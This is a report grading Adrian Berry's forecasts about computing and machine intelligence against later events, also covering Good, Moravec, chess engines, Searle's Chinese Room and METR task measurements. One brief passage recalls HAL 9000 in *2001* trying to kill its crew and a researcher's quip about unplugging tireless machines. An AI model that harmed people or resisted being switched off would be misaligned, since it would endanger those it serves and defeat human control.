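# How Adrian Berry's predictions about computers and intelligent machines turned out

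## Berry's books and columns, and how a forecast can be judged

Adrian Berry (1937–2016) was a British science journalist who wrote about the future. He was science correspondent of the Daily Telegraph, the London newspaper his family had long owned, from 1977 to 1996, and then its consulting editor for science. He inherited the title Viscount Camrose in 2001. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Berry, Adrian*, calls him an enthusiastic advocate of space flight. His books are mostly about physics and spacecraft, with computers as a second interest. He wrote for people without scientific training and expected others to do the same. In Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, a younger science writer recalls that Berry asked over dinner what "chirality" meant. When told it meant "handedness", Berry replied that "handedness" would do.

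### The works and the surviving text

Eight of Berry's books could contain forecasts about computers. The earliest is *The Next Ten Thousand Years* (1974), a bestseller about humanity's future in the universe. The Daily Telegraph published two collections, *From Apes to Astronauts* (1980) and *High Skies and Yellow Rain* (1983). Librarians file only *The Super-Intelligent Machine* (1983) under computing; Open Library's 2011 record lists 182 pages, an index and a five-page bibliography. The other four are *Ice With Your Evolution* (1986), *The Next 500 Years* (1995), *Galileo and the Dolphins* (1996) and *The Giant Leap* (1999), which is about travel to the stars. This report excludes Berry's two novels about a far-future planetary system, *Koyama's Diamond* (1982) and *Labyrinth of Lies* (1984), because a machine in a story isn't a prediction that someone will build one.

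This report does not judge the predictions in any of the eight books, because their text was unavailable. The Internet Archive has a scan of *The Super-Intelligent Machine* (identifier superintelligent00berr), but it would not open. Open Library's 2009 record of *The next 500 years* points to a scan of that book too. This report also lacks the Telegraph columns. A web search found none from the Electronic Telegraph, the paper's early website. Two newspaper archives that may hold reprints, Papers Past in New Zealand and Trove in Australia, have not been searched.

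That leaves one text in Berry's own words, which is little evidence for judging a career of several decades. It is *Cobbling up thought* (1988), a letter in the 4 June issue of the London weekly The Spectator. Berry was answering Matthew Huntbach, a doctoral student working on programs that derive general rules from examples. Huntbach's own letter to the magazine, *Mind my bytes* (1988), had dismissed an article on artificial intelligence as "a load of cobblers". Berry defended the prospects of thinking machines, largely by quoting computer scientists.

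Book Guild Publishing issued the e-book of *The Next 500 Years* in 2015, twenty years after the first edition, and Berry could have changed forecasts in it without saying so. Author Wars lists the e-book at 257 Kindle pages and has no note on revision. Page counts can't show whether the text changed, because sources disagree even about the 1995 hardback, which Author Wars lists at 338 pages and Open Library at 256. Until somebody compares the two texts, a sentence found only in the e-book should be dated 2015.

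Reviewers enjoyed Berry's futurology but had reservations about its rigour and its politics. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds *The Iron Sun* (1977), his book on crossing the universe through black holes, "lively if not altogether rigorous", and calls *The Giant Leap* clearly written but close to a libertarian tract. In Doug's Library's *Berry, Adrian*, a university teacher who was choosing books for a freshman seminar in 1996 credits *The Next 500 Years* with interesting predictions and an effort to justify them from recent history, but objects to a "big, sour dose of politics". Neither reviewer checked a forecast about computers against events, so their opinions don't show how accurate Berry was. His son Jonathan, Britain's AI minister from 2023 to 2024, told Tali Fraser in *Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro* that he must have read *The Super-Intelligent Machine* at about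 eleven, though he turned thirteen in the year it came out.

### Five verdicts

A forecast, for this purpose, is a statement by Berry that something about computers or machines will happen, with or without a date. Each one receives one of five verdicts, as of December 2026:

- Fulfilled: the event happened by the date given, or has happened where Berry gave no date.
- Fulfilled late: the event happened, but after the date given.
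- Failed: the date passed and the event has still not happened, or other events have ruled it out.
- Open: the event has not happened, and either its date lies ahead or Berry gave none.
- Too vague to judge: no observation would show the statement to be right or wrong.

The scheme is lenient towards undated forecasts, which can come true at any time and fail only if events rule them out. Naming a year is riskier, so counting only "Fulfilled" verdicts would reward writers for leaving out dates. A dated forecast's "Failed" verdict can also change to "Fulfilled late" if the event later occurs.

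### A worked example: Good's forecast of 1965

I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His best-known forecast concerns what he called an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted on organism.earth). This report treats the "super-intelligent machine" in Berry's title as the same thing. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

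Good had earlier named a year. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, quotes a passage in which he imagined a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard, then a far more expensive one equal to a baby and, for a little more money, a "baby Newton", which people could educate and set to designing its own successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965, instead of naming a year, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

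The verdict depends mostly on Good's definition. Because he wrote "all the intellectual activities" and "any man however clever", a machine that beat everyone at one game, or at arithmetic, would not have met his standard. If he had required only a machine that calculates faster than any person, the forecast would have come true before he made it. A grader who loosens "all" to "many" can mark a failed forecast as correct on the same facts.

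The date makes the forecast checkable. The twentieth century ended on 31 December 2000 and no such machine existed, so the verdict is Failed. Without the date the verdict would be Open, because machines in 2026 surpass people at much intellectual work but not all of it. If somebody builds such a machine later, the verdict on Good's forecast will change to Fulfilled late.

Graders tend to make mistakes with forecasts that state a probability. Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *I. J. Good*, marks his forecast "incorrect" because the century ended with no machine matching general human intelligence. But Good said only that the chance of such a machine was above one half. If the true chance was 60 per cent, even a perfectly judged forecast would have had a 40 per cent chance of looking wrong.

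A single miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor. Suppose the events that a good forecaster calls "more probable than not" occur 60 per cent of the time, and those that a poor forecaster describes this way occur 20 per cent of the time. The good forecaster misses with probability 0.4 and the poor one with probability 0.8, so one miss doubles the odds that the forecaster is the poor one. Ten independent misses would multiply the odds by 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, which would settle the question for most purposes. But forecasts about machine intelligence are seldom independent. If the whole field moves slowly, ten forecasts with the same deadline fail for the same reason and count for little more than one.

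Good's wording also leaves the size of his error undefined. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. When the event does not happen, a stated probability of 0.6 scores 0.36 and one of 0.9 scores 0.81. "More probable than not" covers everything above 0.5, so Good's score could lie anywhere between 0.25, the score for a 50-50 guess, and 1. The fair way to record his forecast is to mark the event Failed and note his probability beside it, without judging whether that probability was sound.

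### How others have scored old forecasts

Dan Luu reviewed futurists' records at length to find out which methods of prediction work. To avoid picking favourites, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. All had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent, and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Buckminster Fuller had left too few gradable predictions for a firm rating, and none of those Luu could find had come true. Luu gave four others no percentage, because Jacque Fresco and Gerard K. O'Neill had mostly written about times still to come, and John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler had been too vague.

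For contrast, Luu added people remembered as having predicted well, and acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, so a percentage means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. Luu found that the accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from past errors, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything and rarely reviewed their mistakes.

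Kurzweil's case shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader's standard. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7 per cent. Luu also traced how the date of one prediction kept moving. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year; by 2016 he was giving 2029 for much the same prediction. Each version of such a forecast needs its own verdict, because otherwise the forecaster can keep it Open indefinitely by moving the date.

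In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) set out to develop tools for judging predictions about AI and tried them on five famous cases. They first extract a falsifiable claim, one that some observation could contradict, and take its most reasonable version without strengthening or weakening it to suit the grader. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. It is hard to see what would test that argument, but the intuition behind it yields a testable claim, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They also separate dated predictions from conditional ones of the form "if X happens, so will Y". Under the five verdicts, a conditional forecast stays Open until its condition is met.

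The five cases suggest that credentials are a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy. The proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that gave the field its name, came from leading scientists and would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day, but it was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field, was prescient. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found them better than Armstrong and colleagues had expected, but found his own assessment of them badly off. Luu checked a different set of Kurzweil's predictions, so the two results can both stand. *How We're Predicting AI*, an earlier paper by Armstrong and one of those colleagues, Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another. Armstrong and colleagues add that experts' dates did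 not visibly differ from those of non-experts. Berry was a journalist who reported what experts told him, and on this evidence neither his lack of technical standing nor his sources' expertise made much difference to how accurate his dates were likely to be.

Five famous predictions can't give a success rate, however, because famous predictions aren't a representative sample. Suppose a writer makes 100 forecasts and 20 come true, a success rate of 20 per cent. Admirers remember half of the hits and a tenth of the misses, which leaves 10 hits and 8 misses, or 56 per cent. Detractors do the reverse and remember 2 hits and 40 misses, or 5 per cent. People can also remember a forecast as more accurate than it was. They credit Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he once said that the world would adopt an accounting system for wealth based on energy, but Luu listened to the whole interview and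 found that Bitcoin is not close to the system Fuller described.

A related bias affects who makes forecasts. AI Impacts, in *AI Timelines*, reasons that people optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and estimates that this makes the experts' predicted dates earlier by something like decades. The optimists a science correspondent interviews may already be unrepresentative.

The usual protection is to choose a text before knowing how its forecasts turned out, then grade every forecast in it. This is possible only with Berry's 1988 letter. It helps that the letter survives because it was in a magazine's archive, not because a prediction in it became famous. But Berry wrote it to win an argument, and people arguing with a sceptic tend to put forward their most confident claims.

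## Forecasts about computing power and automation, against measurements

Berry's 1988 letter is about machines that think. There is less evidence of what he predicted about things that can be counted, such as the price of computers or the number of robots. It consists of a few sentences that readers and reviewers copied from his books, and some paraphrases. None of these contains a figure, and they are not a fair sample of his forecasts because readers chose them.

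### Mechanisation, screens and taxes

The oldest passage is from the last chapter of Berry's bestseller *The next ten thousand years* (1974). He credited the English philosopher Francis Bacon with giving new force to a "long-term trend towards ever greater mechanisation". He wrote that Hitler and Mao had rebelled against Bacon's philosophy and failed, and that all later rebels would fail too: "The Baconian scheme can be delayed, but it cannot be stopped."

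Mechanisation has continued. The world had a few thousand industrial robots when the book came out, and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.7 million at work in 2024. But no outcome could prove Berry's prediction wrong, because even if a country gave up machinery for a century, a defender could call that a delay. The verdict is Too vague to judge. His argument is also weak. Two failed rebellions can't establish a law for all future politics, and Hitler's Germany is an odd example of a revolt against machinery, since it built jet aircraft and ballistic missiles.

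A Goodreads reviewer of the same book says Berry argued for a healthy space industry in vacuum tubes and CRT monitors, the bulky glass screens of the time, presumably because orbit already supplies a vacuum. This report gives no verdict on the claim, because the reviewer doesn't quote the passage and Berry may have meant only that orbital factories could make tubes cheaply, not that they would. If he did mean that they would, the forecast looks wrong, since flat panels have replaced CRTs almost everywhere.

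The third case is from *The Giant Leap* (1999), his book on star travel. According to the review *Adrian Berry*, he predicted that the internet and encryption would bring down government and taxes. The reviewer quotes only his evidence: "Government is rapidly weakening while the power of private entrepreneurs is growing stronger." That sentence describes 1999, so it can't be graded as a forecast, but the paraphrased prediction can be compared with tax revenue. Taxes took about a third of national income, on average, in the OECD's member countries in 2000, and they still do. Strong encryption spread to nearly every phone and web browser without bringing down government or taxes, probably because governments collect much of their tax through employers and shops, which encryption doesn't hide.

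BookPage (2001) mentions that the same book discusses the growth in vehicles' top speeds, so Berry did reason from past growth. But the reviewer gives no starting speed or rate, and the example concerns vehicles rather than computers.

Nobody quotes Berry on jobs, though people were discussing how computers would affect employment when he was writing about them. In 1985 NZPA-Reuter's *Technology accepted by British, says survey* reported on a study of 1,200 manufacturing workplaces by the Policy Studies Institute, a British research body. The study found that microchip-controlled machines had eliminated relatively few jobs and met little union opposition. There is no evidence that Berry forecast rapid mass unemployment, but these findings would have been early evidence against any such forecast from that period.

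### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Berry's quoted sentences contain no starting figure or growth rate, so they offer no extrapolation to test. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing in the same decades and published both. His numbers show how a forecast of this kind can be checked.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. The retina's four layers of cells detect edges and movement, and computer-vision programs do something similar. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do this work as fast as the retina, and ten thousand times as many, or ten trillion, to match the whole brain. He also estimated that machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years for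 most of the century, which means it doubled about every two years. At that rate, he expected hardware to match the brain in less than fifty years.

The brain figure changed over time. Fifteen years earlier, Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, had put the brain at about a million PDP-10s. The PDP-10, a common research computer, carried out a million instructions a second, so his estimate came to one trillion instructions a second. One of his two methods was to count neurons. He assumed 40 billion of them, each able to change state a thousand times a second, which gave 40 trillion bits a second. A PDP-10 managed roughly 10 million, so the ratio was four million, which he rounded to "about a million".

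Moravec's other estimate was based on vision and contains an arithmetic error. He estimated that the visual cortex does the equivalent of 10,000 simple retinal operations a second, but wrote this as 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. A program of the day managed 30 an hour, so it was about 1.2 million times slower than the cortex, rather than the 100,000 times he calculated. He assumed that the visual cortex was a tenth of the brain, so the corrected estimate for the whole brain is 12 million PDP-10s, or 12 trillion instructions a second, which is close to his 1993 figure.

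Moravec raised the requirement again in December 1999, to 100 trillion instructions a second, in his Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*. His published estimates had grown a hundredfold in 21 years. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it grows a hundredfold in about 13, so even a hundredfold error about the brain moves the predicted date by only about 13 years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds.

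### The extrapolation worked through

The 1978 paper is the easiest to test, because Moravec gave a price. At the time, $10 million bought a scientific computer more than 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Matching his estimate of the brain's computing power would take ten thousand of those machines, at a cost of $100 billion. The cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, which is a 10,000-fold drop over twenty years, so the same power should have cost $10 million in 1998.

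The nearest real machine is ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US government's nuclear weapons programme. It first passed a trillion operations a second in December 1996, while still partly assembled, and cost about $55 million, or roughly $22 million in 1978 dollars. The speed arrived a little early, at about twice the forecast price, which is very good for a twenty-year extrapolation across a factor of 10,000. The comparison is rough, because ASCI Red's score measures arithmetic on long decimal numbers, and a PDP-10 instruction was often something simpler. Prices kept falling. The blog Afflictor points to an essay by John Lanchester in the London Review of Books, which begins with the programme that paid for ASCI Red and describes how a child's toy came to have a supercomputer's power within a few years.

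The slower rate that Moravec used in 1993 was too cautious. He expected a robot's onboard computer to perform a billion instructions a second from about 2000. At his rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, such a computer would reach ten trillion around 2027. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, passed ten trillion operations a second in 2017 and cost $699. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 100 trillion. One home computer can now have the processing power that Moravec forecast for 2050 in his 1999 article.

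Supercomputers beat Moravec's rate by a wider margin. The fastest machine on the first Top500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, did about 60 billion operations a second in June 1993. At Moravec's rate, the leader would have reached around 4 quadrillion by November 2025. The leader that month, El Capitan in California, did 1.8 quintillion, over 400 times as many. Some of that gap comes from higher spending, since governments now buy far larger machines.

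Some physicists had doubted that the growth could last. One of them, in The Independent's *Technological Notes*, accepted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, had held for fifty years, but warned that forecasts of robots inheriting the earth would run into "the laws of physics". He was partly right, because individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s. Most of the growth since has come from running thousands of them side by side. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on work that can be divided in this way, and recognising images and producing text with neural networks both divide up very well.

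### Why the speed was not enough

In 2002 Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling computer that did about 36 trillion operations a second, more than three times Moravec's 1993 figure for a brain. Its speed alone did not make it intelligent. Nobody had a program that would have made it see, talk or plan like a person, and nobody would for many years.

Moravec never claimed that it would. He estimated only how fast a computer must be to run a program as capable as a brain, supposing that somebody has written the program. He thought that AI research had imitated some parts of rational thought, and that these were "only about one millionth of the problem". Reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing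 and moving for hundreds of millions of years and have large, efficient brain areas for it, while abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it.

Memory sets another limit, which Moravec found a way to measure. If a machine's next state can be any of N equally likely states, the step carries log₂ N bits. Moravec divided this by the time the step takes to get what he called compute power. Compute energy is the logarithm of the number of states the machine can ever reach, and roughly equals its memory. A PDP-10 had a power of about 10 million bits a second and an energy of about 10 million bits. Left to itself, it could therefore work at full effectiveness for one second before reaching a state it could have reached sooner by another route. A much faster processor with the same memory would only have reached that point earlier.

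Fast hardware still mattered because it let researchers run experiments. Moravec complained in 1978 that many critical experiments were impossible on such small, slow computers. In 1993 he expected robots to get their skills from learning programs on supercomputers about a hundred times as powerful as the computers they carried. AI companies now do much the same, training a model on a very large installation and running it on a smaller one. The extra speed helped to produce the missing software, but only after people had invented training methods that could use it. A columnist in The Independent, writing about Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, was about right to say that a lot of work remained before raw power would become "even rudimentary intelligence".

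### Robots in homes and in space

Moravec linked each advance in hardware to a kind of robot. His figure for the brain is 10 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Period | Onboard computer | Compared with | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | a reptile | general-purpose seeing, handling and moving |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | a mammal | learning from its own successes and failures |
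| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | a primate | rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | a human | reasoning |

The last hardware figure looks like a misprint, because it is below Berry's own estimate for a brain and his growth rate would give 30 million.

The predicted computing power arrived early, but the robots were late. In 1999 *Rise of the Robots* still predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with minds something like a lizard's, "capable of carrying out simple chores" such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage. The forecast could be defended on a generous reading of "capable", because in 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, got a PR2, a person-sized wheeled robot that cost about $400,000, to fold towels, at some 25 minutes each. As a forecast of what people would have at home, it failed. Millions of households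 owned robot vacuum cleaners by then, but these were discs that could only vacuum. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 person-sized home robot, with human operators ready to steer it remotely through chores it couldn't manage.

Moravec observed in that article, which Scientific American later reprinted, that experts in the 1950s expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two, but hardly anyone foresaw computers spreading through everyday life. In 1978 he predicted that calculators and computer games would merge with television and the telephone into a "universal information utility" giving two-way access to the world's knowledge. He set no date, and the prediction counts as Fulfilled because of the web and the smartphone.

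In the same paper, Moravec thought that robot mines and factories making more robots, on the moon or among the asteroids, ought to be a lucrative investment "once the machines are good enough", because robots don't need the heavy equipment that keeps people alive in space. The attraction is compound growth. If every factory built one copy of itself each year, a single factory would become 1,024 in ten years. No such factory exists, and the forecast stays Open because nobody has yet built machines that are good enough.

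Several readers remember that Berry wanted to take Jupiter apart and use the material to build a structure around the sun. That seems to require machines that build more machines, but none of these readers quotes him on what would do the work, so there is no forecast about machines to grade.

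## Forecasts about machine intelligence, against contests, tests and research results

Berry's 1988 letter to The Spectator contains three forecasts about machine intelligence, and he gave no dates for them. His own forecast is that computers will learn to beat chess grandmasters. The other two, which he took from computer scientists, concern what would follow from that success. The letter contains no forecasts about conversation, translation, creativity or consciousness, or about a machine that outdoes people at everything.

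Berry also predicted that his opponent, the doctoral student Matthew Huntbach, was "unlikely to become a successful computer scientist". Huntbach became a lecturer in computer science at Queen Mary, University of London, and co-wrote a book on programming software agents.

### Berry's argument for thinking machines

Berry's case that people could teach machines to think runs roughly like this:

1. Game-playing programs had gone from beating their own author at draughts to beating every chess player below grandmaster, and they would get past the grandmasters too.
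2. Good chess requires genuine thinking, because programmers tell the machine only the rules and the objective, and it invents its own way of winning.
3. So a machine that plays good chess is thinking.
4. Chess is so complex that people could soon adapt a machine that mastered it to far more important work.

The progress was real but more limited than Berry made it sound. Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM did learn. It scored each position on features Samuel had supplied, such as the number of pieces, and adjusted the weight of each feature by comparing the score with the one a few moves later. The backgammon victory came in 1979, when a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one, though Berliner admitted that the program had been lucky with the dice.

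Berry was wrong about what programmers told a chess machine. They wrote the procedure for searching through possible moves and the formula for scoring a position, and they usually added a library of standard openings. His description better fits AlphaZero, which DeepMind started in 2017 with the rules of chess, a general search method and an untrained neural network. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. Berry's description doesn't count as a prediction of AlphaZero, because he was describing how he thought machines already worked in 1988.

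The inference from playing chess well to thinking is weak, even if the earlier steps of the argument are correct. People have to think to play chess well, but a machine may get the same result some other way. People also have to think to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but hardly anyone concludes that a pocket calculator thinks.

Berry also misquoted Huntbach in answering him. Huntbach had written in The Spectator that "machine learning" had hardly progressed at discovering how to do things, but Berry quoted him as saying this about "machines". Machine learning means programs that improve through examples or practice, and of Berry's three games only draughts answers Huntbach's complaint. Berliner had written by hand the rules his backgammon program used to judge positions, and chess programmers did the same.

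But Huntbach was too pessimistic. The article that had started the quarrel, by Myles Harris in The Spectator (1988), contained better evidence against him. Harris had sat in front of WISARD, a machine at Brunel University that learned to tell up to 16 faces apart. After scanning him for 15 seconds, it could distinguish him from one of its developers, even when he pulled faces to confuse it. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had published a well-known paper on backpropagation, the method people still use to train neural networks.

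Huntbach's example of how little machines could learn is now out of date. He described a prize-winning dissertation that culminated in a system that learned, "with much prompting", to sort a list of numbers into order. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, a system based on AlphaZero, discovered faster ways to sort very short lists, and programmers added them to a standard library for the C++ language. Berry was right that Huntbach was too pessimistic, but mostly for reasons Berry didn't give.

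### A quotation thirty years old

To show what beating the grandmasters would mean, Berry quoted "three scientists" who had written "recently" in the IBM Journal of Research and Development. According to his quotation, machines that beat them "will have penetrated to the very core of human intellectual endeavour".

The passage was almost certainly thirty years old. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in that journal in October 1958 that if one could devise a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Berry's version changes "would seem to have" to "will have" and adds "very". He may have found the line quoted without its date.

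The date matters because Huntbach had complained that books on AI from the 1960s made "very embarrassing reading", with their confident predictions of thinking and speaking robots within a couple of decades, and that people seldom mocked failed forecasters. Berry replied with a line from the same generation of optimists and presented it as new. Simon and Newell had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. If Deep Blue's win in 1997 counts, that forecast was Fulfilled late, by thirty years.

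The claim about the "core of human intellectual endeavour" is too vague to judge, because nobody has said what observations would show whether a machine had reached that core.

### Beating the grandmasters

Berry called grandmasters the "last hurdle" and wrote about "when" machines would clear it. Earlier in 1988, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had said that no computer would beat a grandmaster in tournament play before 2000. That November, five months after Berry's letter, a program called Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California.

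IBM hired Deep Thought's developers, who went on to build Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it in 1996. IBM then doubled its processing power, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books, and he lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Some people took the result as humanity's surrender, and others were surprised that a person could still compete with so much calculating power.

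One narrow win in six games doesn't quite satisfy Berry's wording, because he wrote of players whom machines could "routinely defeat". Routine defeats came within a decade. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top players, by 5½ to ½, and in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. The forecast is Fulfilled on either reading. It was a good forecast, although Berry gave no date, so it couldn't have been wrong about timing.

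Deep Blue's way of playing counted against Berry's claim that chess needs thought. A writer in The Independent guessed that Kasparov might look at 500 sequences of moves before deciding, while the machine went through some 100 billion, or 200 million times as many. The writer added that even its programmers would not call it intelligent. A month after the match, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed a book on computer chess for the journal Science. In the review, *AI as Sport* (1997), he took the huge amount of computing as "a measure of our limited understanding" of the principles of AI. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mostly very fast fruit flies.

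### From chess to human affairs

The boldest forecast in the letter came from Berliner, a programmer and former world correspondence chess champion. Berry quoted him as saying that a machine that mastered chess "could soon be adapted into one which could manage much of human affairs". Berry ended his letter with this quotation and expressed no reservation about it, so it is fair to treat it as a forecast he adopted.

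The forecast is conditional and became testable once a machine had mastered chess. Deep Blue never played again after 1997 and ended up in a museum, as The Irish Times' *A Bolt from Deep Blue* (2017) recounts. Adapting it would have been hard, because much of its speed came from hundreds of custom chips that could only analyse chess positions.

AlphaZero is better evidence for Berliner's forecast, because its method was general. The same program learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, and AlphaDev's work on sorting shows that the approach could be useful outside games. But all these tasks have exact rules and a clear measure of success, which human affairs mostly lack, and people often disagree about what success would be. Nine years after AlphaZero and 29 after Deep Blue, no adapted chess machine manages much of human affairs, so the forecast has Failed on any ordinary meaning of "soon".

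AI systems do a good deal of office work in 2026, but they did not come mainly from game-playing research, the route Berliner forecast. They are language models, trained at first to predict text, and their basic design comes from a 2017 Google paper on machine translation. Game-playing research did contribute, since developers now also train these models by trial and error, somewhat as AlphaZero learned.

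Berry proposed no safeguard for a machine with that much responsibility. Harris had raised the question in his article when he asked a Dr Mowforth, of the Turing Institute in Glasgow, about living beside purposeful machines that never rest. Mowforth answered, "Pull out the 13-amp plug." Harris wasn't reassured, because researchers were trying to build biological computers that would draw their power from sunlight. Mowforth worried about the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan, in which machines would control other machines without human intervention. Good had been more hopeful in 1965. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes Good's claim that humanity's survival depended on building a super-intelligent machine early.

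Berry's son told Fraser that his father was "very, very keen" on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 tries to kill the crew. His enthusiasm for the film doesn't show whether Berry expected real machines to behave like HAL.

### Conversation and the Chinese Room

In the Spectator exchange, Harris rather than Berry made a dated forecast about conversation. He wrote that within ten years, by 1998, people would be able to telephone an "intelligent data base" and ask when Napoleon was born, and it might reply, "Which Napoleon do you mean?" In 1998 a few experimental systems could answer spoken questions by telephone, but only on narrow subjects such as the weather. Services with the general knowledge Harris described did not become available to the public until about 25 years later. His forecast was Fulfilled late.

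The best-known argument that a machine could answer correctly without understanding anything is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 and repeated in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 1984. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters it lists in reply. His answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks in the room, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shape. He concludes that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

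Much of the AI that ordinary people came across in the 1980s did look like the rulebook. A reviewer in Sinclair User, a magazine for owners of Sinclair home computers, described a program in Hartnell's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence* that drew conclusions of the form "if a and b are true then c is also true", and noted that every program in the book used conventional techniques.

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes what he has to prove, because a person who had memorised so many rules might contain a second mind that did understand. Other critics proposed connecting the program to cameras and a robot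 body, so that its symbols were tied to real things, but Searle answered that the camera's signals would just be more symbols to him.

Berry doesn't reply to Searle in his letter, although his claim that good chess needs "genuine 'thinking'" is open to the same objection. Searle applied the objection to chess in 1999. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess, receives symbols that stand for positions, and looks up the winning move. The objection would still apply if the machine had invented its own method, as AlphaZero largely did, because a man could follow that method without understanding chess.

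Searle's Chinese Room argument doesn't affect the verdicts. Searle allowed from the start that the room's answers could be perfect, so no chess result or examination score could refute him, and his argument doesn't count against a forecast about performance. Berry would have needed to answer it only to defend his claim that the machines think.

Huntbach's objection was more practical. He argued that if a statistician used a computer to find a common factor among cancer patients, the statistician had made the discovery and the computer was a tool. This claim can be tested, at least in part, and events in 2026 went against it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods, unless a very large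 class of hard problems turns out to be easy. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. People chose the problem, but they did not supply the idea behind the proof.

### One field, most paid work, or all intellectual work

If Berry wrote that machines would surpass human intelligence but gave no date, the verdict as of December 2026 would depend on how much of human intelligence he meant.

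If he meant one field, the forecast would be Fulfilled, because a single example is enough and chess has provided one for about twenty years. Mathematics is a stronger example than chess, because people value proving an open conjecture for its own sake and the answer isn't known in advance. But mathematicians also choose questions and explain results, and a proof doesn't show that a machine is better at those.

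Most paid work is harder to judge. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length had reached up to 27 hours, or over three working days, for public models on difficult tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. If a mistake that ruins the task is equally likely in every hour of work, a model at the 27-hour level completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5 to the power t/27. That gives 81 per cent for an eight-hour task, 36 per cent for a 40-hour task and less than 2 per cent for a 160-hour task, which is about a month's work. These figures could soon be out of date. METR found that the length models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would complete half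 of all month-long tasks of this kind by about August 2027.

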